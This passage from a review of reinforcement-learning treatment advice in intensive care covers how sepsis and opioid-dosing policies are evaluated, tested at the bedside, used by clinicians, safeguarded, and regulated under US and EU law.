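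*Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a review, warns that off-policy evaluations may not hold in other settings or as practice changes, and recommends treating most such results as hypotheses. Before adopting a policy from elsewhere, a hospital should repeat the evaluation on its own recent records, using estimates of how likely its own clinicians are to choose each treatment.

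### Policies trained on different rewards

Developers sometimes compare policies by the total reward each one earns, but this is meaningless if the rewards differ. In the earlier organ support example, X earns 80 points under the survival reward and Y earns 76 under the other reward. Comparing these totals would seem to favour X, but only one of the rewards counts days on support. Putting both rewards on the same scale doesn't help, since each policy has an advantage under the reward it learned from.

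It is better to estimate survival, days on organ support and other outcomes separately for every policy, using the same patients and methods. Readers can then apply their own weights. If a policy takes a patient's preference weights as an input, developers can repeat the evaluation with several fixed sets of weights, although old records won't show how people with those preferences respond to treatment.

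### Agreement with clinicians

A high rate of agreement with clinicians mostly shows that a policy resembles current practice, though that is reassuring. Developers can also train a policy to agree more often. In *From Black Box to Bedside*, adding an imitation term to the training of a sepsis policy raised its agreement with clinicians from 0.231 to 0.906 without lowering its estimated value. The policy trained with this term may be easier to accept, but it has little room to improve on clinicians' decisions because it nearly always matches them.

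*Support-Constrained Offline Policy Improvement for Pediatric ECMO from Limited Clinical Data* (2026) studies children on a machine that takes over the work of the heart or lungs. Its "Performance-Safety Balance Score" combines a policy's estimated value with its closeness to past decisions. Rewarding closeness is a reasonable caution when data are scarce, but it is safe only if the past decisions were safe, and a policy that corrects a harmful habit loses points for doing so. In Ren and Liao's study, the sepsis model that better predicted doctors' doses was also the one that reduced treatment as lactate rose.

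Agreement with clinicians is still worth reporting because it affects how much readers can trust the other figures. In Tang and Wiens's simulations, estimates became less accurate as policies moved further from past care. A policy that often disagrees with clinicians may be much better or much worse than they are, and the records may not show which.

### What an evaluation report should show

- **The evidence behind the estimate.** Give the number of patients, the number of decisions per patient and the effective sample size, both overall and for the sickest patients. State how many patients' care matched the policy from start to finish.
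- **More than one method.** Include a doubly robust estimate and fitted Q evaluation, with models separate from those used in training. Show results with and without capped weights.
- **Simple competitors.** Compare the policy with actual care, a random policy, a constant dose and an ordinary clinical rule.
- **How the policy was chosen.** State how many candidates the developers tried, and confirm that the final test used patients who played no part in training or selection.
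- **Separate outcomes.** Report survival, time on organ support, side effects and patients' own ratings where they exist, then show how the ranking changes with different preference weights.
- **Sensitivity to design.** Repeat the evaluation with other step lengths, discount factors and reward weights, and report the results that weaken the case.
- **Hidden reasons for treatment.** Name the most likely missing facts, including goals of care. Give E-values for both the estimate and the weaker end of its interval.
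- **Annotations.** Say who made them, what they could see and where the annotations entered the calculation. Give the estimate without them, and test the annotators on treatments whose results the records contain.
- **Each setting and group.** Break the results down by hospital, department and type of patient, with an effective sample size for each.
- **Disagreements.** Have clinicians who did not design the policy review the cases where it differs most from past care, and publish what they found.

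## Introducing a system at the bedside

An evaluation on past records estimates what would happen if clinicians followed the policy's recommendations. In a hospital, they may follow all of the advice, part of it or none of it. The hospital therefore has to test how people use the system as well as the system itself, and it should start where mistakes can't hurt anyone.

### Stages of testing

| Stage | What happens | What the hospital can learn |
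|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Clinicians treat invented or past patients with the system's advice | Whether they understand the advice and catch dangerous doses |
| Shadow running | The system runs on current patients' records, but the treating team can't see its advice | Whether the software works with live data, and how often its advice is missing, odd or dangerous |
| Advice shown, with free override | Treating clinicians see the advice and may do something else | Whether it fits their work and how it changes treatment |
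| Randomised trial | Chance decides which patients' clinicians see the advice | Whether patients do better |

Shadow running can expose faults that no old dataset contains, such as laboratory results that reach the software three hours late. It can't show whether the advice would help, because patients still get ordinary care. Comparing the hidden advice with what doctors did is still off-policy evaluation and has all the same problems.

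Some developers want more evidence before they connect a system to a ward. *Evaluating AI-based comprehensive clinical decision support for sepsis and ARDS* (Angeli Gazola, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) describes a planned "Clinician Turing Test" of a system that advises on patients with sepsis and lung failure. The researchers aim to recruit 350 clinicians, who will each read nine cases with a treatment plan and guess whether the plan came from the system or from the patient's own doctors. If the clinicians can't tell, the researchers will count this as a strong early sign of safety. That result would at least suggest that the plans aren't bizarre, but a plan can look human because it repeats a common human mistake, and clinicians might recognise a system's plan because it is better than usual. The researchers will also ask clinicians how safe and appropriate each plan is, which seems the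 more useful question.

### The AI Clinician's hospital studies

Imperial College London, the sponsor of the AI Clinician's hospital studies, planned to go through these stages in order. The first study, *AI Clinician XP1*, received a favourable ethics opinion in January 2022. It was to start with simulation, move to shadow running in two NHS trusts (groups of British public hospitals), and then show the advice to clinicians. The registry entry, *Passive Evaluation in Operational Environment of the AI Clinician Decision Support System*, gives a target of 15 patients. During shadow running, off-duty intensive-care doctors reviewed batches of patients' data, so the recommended doses couldn't influence care.

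The next study, Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP2*, was designed to put the system on dedicated bedside computers in four intensive care units, three in one trust and one in another. Its target is 64 participants, and only doctors would use the system. The study aims to test whether the system can run in real time in a working unit, in preparation for a large randomised trial.

XP2 was due to run from February to June 2023, according to a copy of Imperial College London's registry entry last updated on the planned start date. That copy lists the study's status as unknown, while another lists it as not yet enrolling. XP1's status is "enrolling" in one copy of Imperial's entry and "unknown" in another. Neither study appears to have published results. Eight years after Komorowski and colleagues described the AI Clinician, there is still no public evidence of how patients fare when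 their doctors can see its advice.

XP2 excludes patients who are not for full treatment, such as those who are not to have vasopressors. This is sensible because the policy's inputs include nothing about patients' wishes. In ordinary use, though, staff would need a reliable way to switch the system off for these patients, including those whose goals change during their stay.

A study of this size can't measure survival. The XP1 entry estimates that the AI Clinician could cut deaths by 10% in relative terms. If 20% of patients would otherwise die, the trial has to distinguish 20% from 18%. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of patients needed in each group is roughly

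7.84 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two death rates. That comes to about 6,000 patients per group. If doctors follow the advice only enough to get half the benefit, the difference shrinks to one percentage point and the trial needs about four times as many. How clinicians respond to the advice therefore has to be known before anyone can plan the trial.

### How clinicians use the advice

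Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, rebuilt the AI Clinician on newer data and watched 24 intensive-care clinicians use it while thinking aloud. Each clinician treated four patients from real records, the first without advice and the other three with it. The researchers chose moments when the model disagreed with what most doctors had done.

Seven clinicians ignored the advice in every case. Three considered it and either accepted or rejected it whole, and two relied on at least part of it every time. The other twelve, half of the group, did what Sivaraman and colleagues call negotiating. They might accept the fluid but not the vasopressor, agree with the drug but change the dose, or give fluid first and start the vasopressor a couple of hours later if blood pressure hadn't risen.

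Overall, the clinicians' choices matched the model's about 42% of the time when they could see its advice and 33% when they couldn't. Explanations made the clinicians rate the system as more useful but had no clear effect on their choices.

Some of the clinicians' objections were to the model's design. The fluid doses were lower than they were used to, and one said a 75 mL recommendation was "like sprinkling water on her". Several would not commit to four hours of a risky treatment. Eleven wanted information the model doesn't have, such as an ultrasound scan or the effect of raising the patient's legs, which helps show whether more fluid would work.

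*Exploring the Integration of AI in Sepsis Management* (Micocci, Kettley-Linsell and colleagues, 2024), a small interview study at three London hospitals, found that doctors were happiest with the AI Clinician's advice when it agreed with their own view. When it disagreed, they would ask a colleague. One junior doctor said they would follow it on a night shift only if it matched their own view and was sensible. If most doctors use the system this way, it will mainly reassure them rather than improve their decisions.

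### Explanations and unsafe advice

Developers often hope that explanations will help doctors tell good advice from bad. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023), 86 intensive-care doctors each prescribed fluid and vasopressor for 16 patients. Depending on the patient, a doctor saw no advice, the doses other doctors had chosen, the AI Clinician's doses, or those doses with a list of the variables that had influenced them most.

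Seeing the AI's doses shifted doctors' fluid prescriptions by an average of 90 mL an hour from what doctors prescribed for the same patients unaided. Adding an explanation made no real difference to the fluid shift, which was then 85 mL an hour, and the vasopressor shift stayed the same. Doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were were unrelated to how closely they followed the explained advice, so a satisfaction survey is a poor way to test an explanation.

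That experiment measured the influence of the advice but not its quality. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* tested whether doctors catch dangerous advice. Thirty-eight physicians each examined six simulated patients in a mock intensive care unit, with a mannequin, working monitors and a researcher playing the nurse. They prescribed doses for the next hour, saw a recommendation, and prescribed again. The researchers had made up all the recommendations, and for each physician two of the six were unsafe.

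Physicians said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones if a machine were about to carry them out. The 92% in the paper's abstract also counts unsafe recommendations for which they asked for a senior opinion. A nurse then argued for the unsafe advice, and two junior doctors who had chosen to stop it changed their minds.

The result is encouraging, but the unsafe doses were extreme and the physicians had no other patients to see, so they would probably catch fewer on a busy ward. The false alarms also matter. If one recommendation in 20 is unsafe, 1,000 recommendations include 50 unsafe ones. At the rates in this study, doctors would stop about 42 of those and 276 safe ones, so seven out of eight rejections would be of safe advice. (Safe doesn't mean best, so some of those rejections could still be right.)

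*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) reports usable eye-tracking data from 19 of its physicians. They looked at the screen more often when the advice was unsafe than when it was safe, an average of 962 times against 704. They did not look significantly more at the explanations for unsafe advice, though the group was too small to rule out a difference. A hospital shouldn't count explanations as a safeguard until someone shows that they help doctors reject bad advice.

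### One recommendation or several

The largest of these experiments, in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, used a model whose estimated value on the past records of 6,928 patients was higher than that of actual care. Among patients with abnormal results in many organ systems, the complicated cases doctors most want help with, the model's estimated value was somewhat lower than that of actual care, but this difference could be chance.

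The researchers then gave 228 American physicians up to six such cases. Five specialists had already rated every possible treatment without seeing the model's advice, and the top-rated ones counted as optimal. The researchers randomly chose whether a physician saw one recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or up to three options to avoid. Each physician also decided one case unaided.

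| What physicians saw | Optimal choices | Optimal choices if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 47.1% | |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw one recommendation made far better decisions than they would have by simply following it. When it was poor, they often chose a neighbouring treatment, such as keeping the fluid and changing the vasopressor. Some wrote that the advice had made them think harder about the patient. The aided physicians' advantage over unaided ones was not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't establish that poor advice improves decisions. It does establish that the quality of advice can differ greatly from the quality of the resulting decisions.

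The options did less well, which is a problem for anyone who wants to recommend a set of acceptable treatments. One physician complained that it was "frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence". But these sets listed the treatments with the lowest predicted mortality, and the specialists scored the choices on medical grounds alone. The experiment therefore tested whether a list helps doctors find the medically best treatment, but not whether it helps patients choose by their own priorities, since the participants had no patients to ask.

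### Limits, abstention and expert queries

Since doctors miss some dangerous advice, the system should remove as much of it as possible before they see it. A builder can put these checks between the learned policy and the screen:

1. Check the record. If the blood pressure is missing or impossible, give no recommendation.
2. Remove every treatment that the patient has refused or can't safely have, and every dose outside fixed limits.
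3. Remove treatments that too few similar patients have received.
4. Compare several separately trained models. If they disagree, hold the recommendation and ask an expert.
5. Show what is left, or say that there is no recommendation and why.

The limits in the second step should be written rules outside the learned policy, so that retraining can't weaken them. A penalty in the reward is no substitute. The penalty that Festor and colleagues added to the AI Clinician's reward removed only some of its hazardous recommendations. A fixed rule would have blocked them all, because the hazards were defined by rules. The system also shouldn't reduce a dose to the limit without telling the clinician. If the policy recommends three litres of fluid and the limit is one, something has probably gone wrong, and a clinician who sees only "one litre" won't know that.

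For the third step, Sivaraman and colleagues' interface showed a value for a treatment only if clinicians had chosen it more than five times in that patient state. That minimum is very low. With six patients and a true survival rate of 60%, the estimate has a standard error of 20 percentage points, so it could easily be 40% or 80%. With 100 patients, the standard error is about five points. Builders should base the minimum on how precise the estimate needs to be, and check which patients it leaves without advice, since these will include people with rare conditions.

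*Reinforcement Learning enhanced Online Adaptive Clinical Decision Support* (Qin, Yu and Wang, 2025) combines most of these safeguards in one system that keeps learning while in use. The system trains on a digital twin, a model that predicts how a patient's condition will change after each treatment. The initial policy can choose only treatments that were reasonably likely in the past data. Separate rules check vital signs, doses and drug conflicts, and the system falls back on a conservative treatment if a check fails.

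Five models estimate the Q-value of every treatment. For each treatment, the system divides the standard deviation of the five estimates by the absolute value of their average. It takes the largest result and applies the tanh function, which maps it to between 0 and 1. If this score is above 0.2, the system asks an expert. For example, if the models give a treatment 0.70, 0.75, 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90, the standard deviation is 0.08, the average is 0.80 and the score is 0.10, so that treatment does not trigger a query. Estimates of 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0 and 1.1 give a score of 0.31, so the system asks an expert.

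Like a percentage tolerance, this measure is flawed because it depends on where zero falls on the scale. Subtracting 0.7 from the first five estimates leaves the disagreement between the models unchanged but raises the result to 0.66. Qin and colleagues rescale their rewards to average zero, which makes this problem likely. Comparing the disagreement with the smallest difference that matters clinically would be better. Agreement between the models doesn't prove safety, because five models trained on the same incomplete records can all make the same mistake.

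The system requested expert help at 13% of steps. In a unit with 20 patients and a decision for each every four hours, that would be about 16 questions a day, and someone has to be free to answer them. The published design also collects uncertain cases into a batch, then sends the expert a varied selection. This trains a model efficiently, but it doesn't help a patient whose treatment is uncertain now, because the expert has to be asked before the dose is given.

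Qin and colleagues tested their method on synthetic patients with ten variables and five possible treatments, using a program in place of the expert. They report that every step passed the safety checks, as did every step of the four methods they compared it with, since the score counts only whether a recommendation passes the built-in rules. The score doesn't measure dangers that the rules leave out.

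### When acceptance looks like approval

Once clinicians can see the advice, it affects the records they produce. If a developer retrains the policy on those records, each accepted recommendation counts as evidence that it was right. But clinicians will accept some recommendations because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it.

In the 228-physician experiment, participants chose the model's recommended treatment 8.0% of the time unaided and 26.8% of the time when they saw the recommendation. About 70% of the acceptances therefore happened because the model had made the recommendation, and the increase was not significantly larger when the advice was good. A developer who counted every acceptance as independent agreement would conclude that physicians agreed with the model more than three times as often as they did unaided.

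Retraining on records that the system has influenced can lock in an arbitrary choice. In a hypothetical unit, doctors left to themselves would give drug A to half of patients and drug B to the other half, but they accept the system's recommendation a fifth of the time. If the system recommends A, A's share rises to 60%, and a policy that copies the most common choice will keep recommending it. If the system had started with B, B's share would have risen to 60% instead. Less and less evidence accumulates about the other drug, so if the recommendation is wrong, the mistake becomes harder to find.

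The best remedy is to record the clinician's plan before showing the advice, as in the simulation study. The researchers there measured the influence of the advice as

(final dose − initial dose) / (recommended dose − initial dose)

A doctor who plans 100 mL an hour, sees a recommendation of 300 and prescribes 150 has moved a quarter of the way to the advice, which gives an influence score of 0.25. If the first plan already matches the advice, the formula doesn't apply, and the match is real agreement. If the doctor switches to the advice after seeing it, the developer can't tell whether the doctor was persuaded by a good argument or simply deferred, and should give the acceptance little or no weight until there are outcomes to check it against. The developer can use the first plan as training data about the doctor's judgement and the final dose as the record of what the patient received.

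Writing down a plan takes time and may make some doctors stick to it. A hospital could ask for a written plan at a random sample of decisions instead of every four hours. With ethical approval, it can also withhold the system's advice at random while nobody knows whether the advice helps. Decisions made without the advice show what doctors would do anyway, and a trial's control group already provides them.

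The log has to capture cases where a doctor follows only part of a recommendation, or follows it later. A doctor who accepts the fluid, rejects the vasopressor and then starts it two hours later has given three pieces of feedback, and a single accept-or-reject button would lose most of them. The system should log the response to each drug separately, with the time, the policy version, exactly what was on the screen and the reasons for any override.

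### What randomised trials have found

Very few systems have reached the last stage. Munoz, Fernandez-Araujo and Ruiz-Cacho (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and computerized decision support in adult intensive care*, found ten randomised trials, with about 100,000 patients in all. Five tested AI and five tested other decision support. Eight reported improvements in some part of the process of care, such as how early staff noticed that a patient was getting worse. Only two reported fewer deaths. Both tested systems that predict or warn of deterioration, so their success is weak evidence that a policy that recommends doses would also reduce deaths. Many of the reports left out which version of the software was in use or how clinicians interacted with it, so another hospital would struggle to reproduce the results.

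A trial reported by Clinical Trials Arena shows the same gap between process and outcome. Physicians treated 301 patients with or without feedback from an AI tool on whether their care met SEP-1, an American quality measure for early sepsis treatment. Compliance was 82.9% with the tool and 70.1% without it, but there was no significant effect on admissions to intensive care or on deaths within 30 days. The trial was much too small to detect a modest effect on deaths, but a hospital considering such a tool would have evidence from it only of better compliance.

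A trial of a treatment policy can randomise individual patients or whole wards. If it randomises patients, the same doctors treat both groups, and what they learn from the advice may change how they treat everyone. Randomising wards avoids this but takes more patients. The policy should stay fixed during the trial, or change only by a rule set in advance. If the system is supposed to reflect patients' priorities, the trial should measure both survival and whether treatment matched those priorities.

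A trial in the US Department of Veterans Affairs went further and let the system learn from patients as it treated them. *Patient-Centered Pain Care Using Artificial Intelligence and Mobile Health Tools* (Piette, Krein and colleagues, 2016) describes the plan. Cognitive behavioural therapy helps many people with chronic back pain, but only about half of the department's patients could get it. The standard course is ten weekly one-hour sessions, which is more than some patients need.

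Every patient began with an hour-long telephone session. Each week after that, a reinforcement learning program recommended another hour-long session, a 15-minute call with the therapist, or an automated session by phone. Patients reported their daily step counts to an automated phone line, and the step count was the reward. They also reported how well they were functioning and whether they had practised their skills. The program learned from each patient's progress and from that of similar patients. In simulations beforehand, Piette and colleagues estimated that it would achieve 93% of the usual improvement in physical activity with 44% of the therapists' time.

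The results, published in JAMA Internal Medicine in 2022, covered 278 patients. Disability from back pain was no worse with the adaptive programme than with standard therapy after three and six months, and the adaptive programme took less than half as much of therapists' time. At six months, disability had improved meaningfully in 37% of patients on the adaptive programme, compared with 19% of those on standard therapy.

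This is good evidence that a system can safely learn from patients' reports during treatment, at least when a poor choice does little harm. A patient who gets a short call when an hour-long one would have been better loses a week, and the program can correct itself from the next reports, but it would be indefensible to try out vasopressor doses in the same way.

Although patients supplied the data, the researchers chose the goal. Step counts are easy to collect and harder to exaggerate than a general impression of activity, and walking matters to many people with back pain. But a patient who mainly wants to sleep through the night, or sit through a school play, could improve a great deal without taking an extra step. The program would record no progress and might keep recommending hour-long sessions. A later version could ask each patient at the start what they most want to be able to do,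 and include their reports of progress towards it in the reward.

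## Responsibility and legal duties

Even a carefully tested system will sometimes recommend a treatment that harms a patient. Developers, hospital managers, doctors and the people who supplied feedback all shape its recommendations, and the law doesn't always blame whoever could most easily have prevented the harm.

### A fall on the ward

In a hypothetical case, a 71-year-old woman is in hospital with painful spinal fractures. She tells the admitting nurse that she would rather put up with some pain than be drowsy, because she once fell after taking a sedating drug. The nurse types this into a free-text note.

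The hospital uses a system that recommends opioid doses. It has a field for preference weights but can't read notes. Nobody fills in the field, so the system defaults to a weight of 0.7 on pain relief. This default came from clinicians' overrides. Doctors had often raised the recommended dose because a particular patient wanted more relief, but the training program treated these overrides as medical opinions about all similar patients.

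Suppose the higher and lower doses have the same scores as the strong and mild painkillers in the earlier example. At a weight of 0.7, the higher dose scores 0.65 and the lower dose 0.63. The patient's own weight is about 0.3, and at that weight the lower dose scores 0.67 and the higher dose 0.45. A doctor accepts the higher dose. That night the patient gets up while drowsy, falls and breaks her hip.

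| | What they controlled | What they could have known |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The default weight, which overrides to learn from, what the screen shows | That staff would often leave the field blank, and that the advice changes if the weight falls below 0.67 |
| Hospital | Whether staff must fill in the field, how much time doctors have, whether to install updates | How often the field was blank |
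| Doctor who accepted | The dose, and whether to ask the patient first | What the note said, but not the default weight unless the screen showed it |
| Clinicians who supplied overrides | The treatment of their own patients, and any reason they recorded | Perhaps that a developer would learn from their choices, but nothing about this patient |

The developer could have prevented the fall most easily. The two doses were almost tied at the default weight, so a line on the screen such as "lower dose preferred if staying alert matters more" would have shown the doctor what to ask. The hospital could also have counted the blank fields at any time, and the doctor could have read the note or asked the patient.

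The clinicians who supplied the overrides bear the least responsibility. A doctor who raised the dose for a patient who wanted more relief made a good decision, and the mistake was to apply it to someone else. American malpractice law generally requires a doctor-patient relationship, which they didn't have with this woman. Making them liable would also discourage doctors from overriding bad advice or giving honest reasons for doing so. An expert whom the developer pays to label doses and who does it carelessly bears more responsibility, but would normally answer to the developer.

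### When the FDA treats advice as a medical device

In the United States, a developer's duties depend first on whether the software is a medical device. Congress exempted some decision support in 2016, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the agency's current interpretation of the exemption. According to the text in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the version issued on 29 January, exempt software has to meet four criteria:

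1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns from monitoring equipment.
2. It works with ordinary medical information, such as a test result or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's judgement and does not replace or direct it.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

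For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends explaining in plain language what the software is for, what data it needs, and how and on which patients the developer built and tested it. The output should also show what is known about the individual patient and which inputs are missing. In one of the FDA's examples, a ranked list of depression treatments fails the criterion because doctors can't read the full studies behind it or see which studies best match the patient. A ranked list of chemotherapy drugs passes when it includes that information and the basis for the ranking.

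When a policy uses preference weights, they are part of the basis for its ranking, so a doctor who can't see them can't properly review the ranking. The guidance doesn't state this explicitly, though one example includes patient preferences among the inputs to a treatment plan. In the fall case, the screen should at least have shown that the preference was missing. A system that doesn't collect preferences has no missing field to report, so its developer could satisfy this part of the test more easily than a developer who tried to include them.

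The third criterion favours systems that offer several options, which gives developers a legal reason to use set-valued policies. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Software that makes recommendations directly to patients isn't exempt, so a tool that let this woman enter her own priorities and see the ranking could face more regulation than one that showed the ranking only to her doctor.

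Time-critical advice always fails the fourth criterion, because the FDA thinks a clinician is unlikely to have time to review it. Software that raises an alarm for sepsis or recommends an antidote for poisoning by the heart drug digoxin is therefore a device. But software that interprets a hospital patient's daily blood tests and suggests several intravenous fluids can be exempt. A policy like the AI Clinician, which recommends vasopressor doses for patients in shock, would almost certainly be a device.

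The opioid system is harder to classify because a doctor usually has time to read an explanation before giving a routine dose, but may not when a patient is in agony. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA still hasn't explained when a decision counts as time-critical. The guidance isn't binding, so a developer whose product is near the boundary should ask the agency before selling it.

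### Approving model changes in advance

A system that learns from overrides will change after the FDA has reviewed it. A device maker normally needs a new review for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Section 515C of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in 2022, lets the FDA approve planned changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The FDA recommends that a plan describe the changes, the method for making and testing them, and their likely benefits and risks. The maker can then make those changes without a new application if it follows the plan.

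For the opioid system, the plan should specify which overrides count, how the developer separates patients' requests from medical opinions, and which results would stop an update. It should also limit how far an update can move the default weights. If retraining raised the default from 0.6 to 0.7, the recommendation would switch to the higher dose for every similar patient with a blank field. An update could make this change and still pass a test of how well the system predicts doctors' choices, because those choices moved the default.

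A hospital that retrains a system on its clinicians' overrides is also acting as a developer. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, has proposed that Congress write separate rules for models that academic medical centres build and use. He argues that the law should neither treat them as commercial devices nor leave them unregulated. For now, a hospital should get legal advice before it first retrains a system this way.

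### The disclosure rule that ends in December

Until 28 December 2026, a separate federal rule covers decision support in certified health-record software. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) explains that developers who supply predictive tools with this software must give users access to 31 "source attributes" and apply risk management to the tools. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists the developer, funding source, intended use and training data among these attributes.

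A new rule, HTI-5, removes both requirements. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services* confirms that the government published it on 28 October 2026 and that most of it takes effect two months later. According to Nonalgorithmic, the responsible office argued that clinicians rarely opened the information during care, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that safety was a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. Most public comments opposed the removal, some on the grounds that the information's real readers were the hospital staff who buy and monitor these tools.

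The comments have the better argument. A doctor on a night shift won't read about training data, but a purchasing committee can, and it can later check the developer's claims against the tool's performance. Many tools are also exempt from FDA review, so the FDA can't fill the gap for them. (Makers of software that does count as a device still have to report deaths and serious injuries to the agency.)

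Hospitals can require the same information by contract, as Nonalgorithmic recommends, with a new copy for every update. They should ask for more than the old rule required, because none of its 31 attributes specifically covers how a system weighs one outcome against another. The contract should require the developer to disclose the default weights, the sources of the feedback behind them and any payment-related terms in the reward function. The proposed label for a model's values could present some of this information, but no federal rule requires such a label.

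### European device law and the AI Act

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation has no general exemption for software whose advice a clinician can review. Software intended to inform treatment decisions is a medical device in at least class IIa. It is in class IIb if a wrong decision could cause a serious deterioration in health, and in class III if a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm. An independent organisation (a notified body) must assess software in any of these classes before it is sold. The AI Clinician would probably be in class III, and the opioid system might be too, because an opioid overdose can stop a patient's breathing.

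The AI Act treats AI systems as high-risk if they are medical devices that need this kind of assessment. It adds several duties:

- The developer must manage risks throughout the system's life, check the quality of its training data, keep technical documentation, and build in automatic logs.
- The developer must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, override it and stay aware of automation bias.
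- If the system keeps learning in use, the developer must reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into its training.
- The hospital must follow the instructions, give oversight to staff with the training and authority to do it, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months.

The third duty applies directly to systems that keep learning from overrides, because automation bias will cause some of the acceptances they learn from. The Act also has its own version of advance approval, under which changes that the developer specified at the first assessment do not count as a substantial modification and so do not require a new assessment.

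These high-risk duties don't apply yet. National Law Review reports that an amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products such as medical devices. DQS's *The "Stop-the-Clock" Mechanism Takes Shape* describes a separate proposal, still under negotiation in spring 2026, to remove medical devices from the high-risk rules unless the European Commission later puts them back. The Medical Device Regulation applies in the meantime.

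Liability law is changing sooner, with the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software, applying to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A patient harmed by a defective product doesn't have to prove the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and may presume a defect when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. A doctor's failure to catch the problem doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the patient. The woman in the fall case would still have to show that a silent default weight made the software less safe than people are entitled to expect.

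### Malpractice: following or rejecting the advice

In an American malpractice case, the patient must show that the doctor gave worse care than a reasonably careful doctor would have, and that this caused the harm. Fear of a lawsuit therefore encourages doctors to stay close to standard practice. AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* reports an argument that doctors may reject unusual advice, such as a higher dose, even when it is better for the patient. In Medical Economics' *Inside AI malpractice law* (2025), the law professor Sara Gerke says that the safest use of AI for now is to confirm a doctor's own judgement, though jurors may come to see following AI advice as the reasonable choice.

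Some evidence suggests that jurors already lean that way. Medical Xpress' *Potential jurors favor artificial intelligence* (2021) describes an experiment in which 2,000 American adults each read one of four scenarios. In each scenario, an AI system recommended a standard or nonstandard dose, the physician accepted or rejected it, and the decision harmed the patient. Participants judged physicians more favourably for accepting standard advice than for rejecting it. Rejecting nonstandard advice gave physicians no similar protection, even though they then provided standard care.

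In *Artificial Intelligence Viewed Favorably by Juries, Research Suggests*, Stremitzer, one of the researchers, concludes from this that physicians should accept standard advice unless they strongly suspect it is wrong, and use their judgement on nonstandard advice but accept it when in doubt. This may reduce a doctor's legal risk, but it is poor guidance for treating patients, because an unusual dose that the doctor doubts needs a second opinion.

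Clinicians can face greater legal risk when they disagree with a correct AI. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) asked mock jurors about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. About 73% sided with the patient when an AI system had found the bleed, compared with 56% when there was no AI and 50% when the AI had also missed it. Telling jurors how often the AI made mistakes also affected their verdicts.

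The same team then varied how the radiologist used the AI. In the scenario that AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) describes, the AI flagged the bleed, the radiologist missed it, and the patient received a clot-dissolving drug that made the bleeding worse. Fewer mock jurors sided with the patient if the radiologist had read the scan twice, once without the AI and once with it, than if the radiologist had read it only once. The injury was the same either way, so jurors were giving the radiologist credit for how the scan was read. A clinician who writes down a plan before seeing a recommended dose might earn similar credit, although nobody seems to have tested this.

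These participants read short summaries, whereas real jurors hear witnesses and deliberate, and most claims settle before trial. The experiments also didn't test cases in which a doctor overlooked a patient's wishes. In the fall case, the doctor accepted a standard dose, which was the safest choice in the 2021 experiment, but the patient's lawyer would show the jury the nurse's note.

Even then, the claim may fail on causation. Suppose 6% of similar patients fall on the higher dose and 4% on the lower one. Of every six falls on the higher dose, four would have happened anyway, so the chance that the dose caused this one is about a third, and courts usually require more than one half. The patient would need evidence specific to her, such as a nurse's record that she was hard to wake that evening. Yet if the system gave the higher dose to 1,000 such patients, it would cause about 20 extra falls,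 possibly without one winnable lawsuit. So regulators and hospitals can't rely on lawsuits to reveal a bad default.

### Whether the power to override makes the clinician responsible

Developers often describe their systems as advisory, with the clinician making the final decision. There are good reasons to hold that clinician responsible. Only the doctor can examine the patient, ask what she wants and stop the dose, and a doctor who could blame the software might stop checking it. Under the law in many American states, a manufacturer can also usually meet its duty to warn patients by warning their doctor. Sermo's *Who is responsible when AI makes a medical mistake?* predicts that courts will keep focusing on how the physician interpreted and acted on the output, though few cases involving AI have reached them.

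The reply is that the power to override means little without the time and information to use it. Singh and colleagues estimated a workload of about 500 recommendations a week. Reviewing each one for three minutes would take about 25 hours. Automation bias makes a hurried doctor more likely to accept a bad recommendation. In the fall case, even a careful doctor couldn't have seen that the system had assumed a weight of 0.7. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone" because they take the blame for a system they had little control over.

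In the US, the FDA regulates time-critical software partly because clinicians are unlikely to have time to review its advice, but a malpractice court may still ask why the doctor failed to review it. In a 2023 case about credit scores, the EU's highest court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it, even though the lender makes the final decision.

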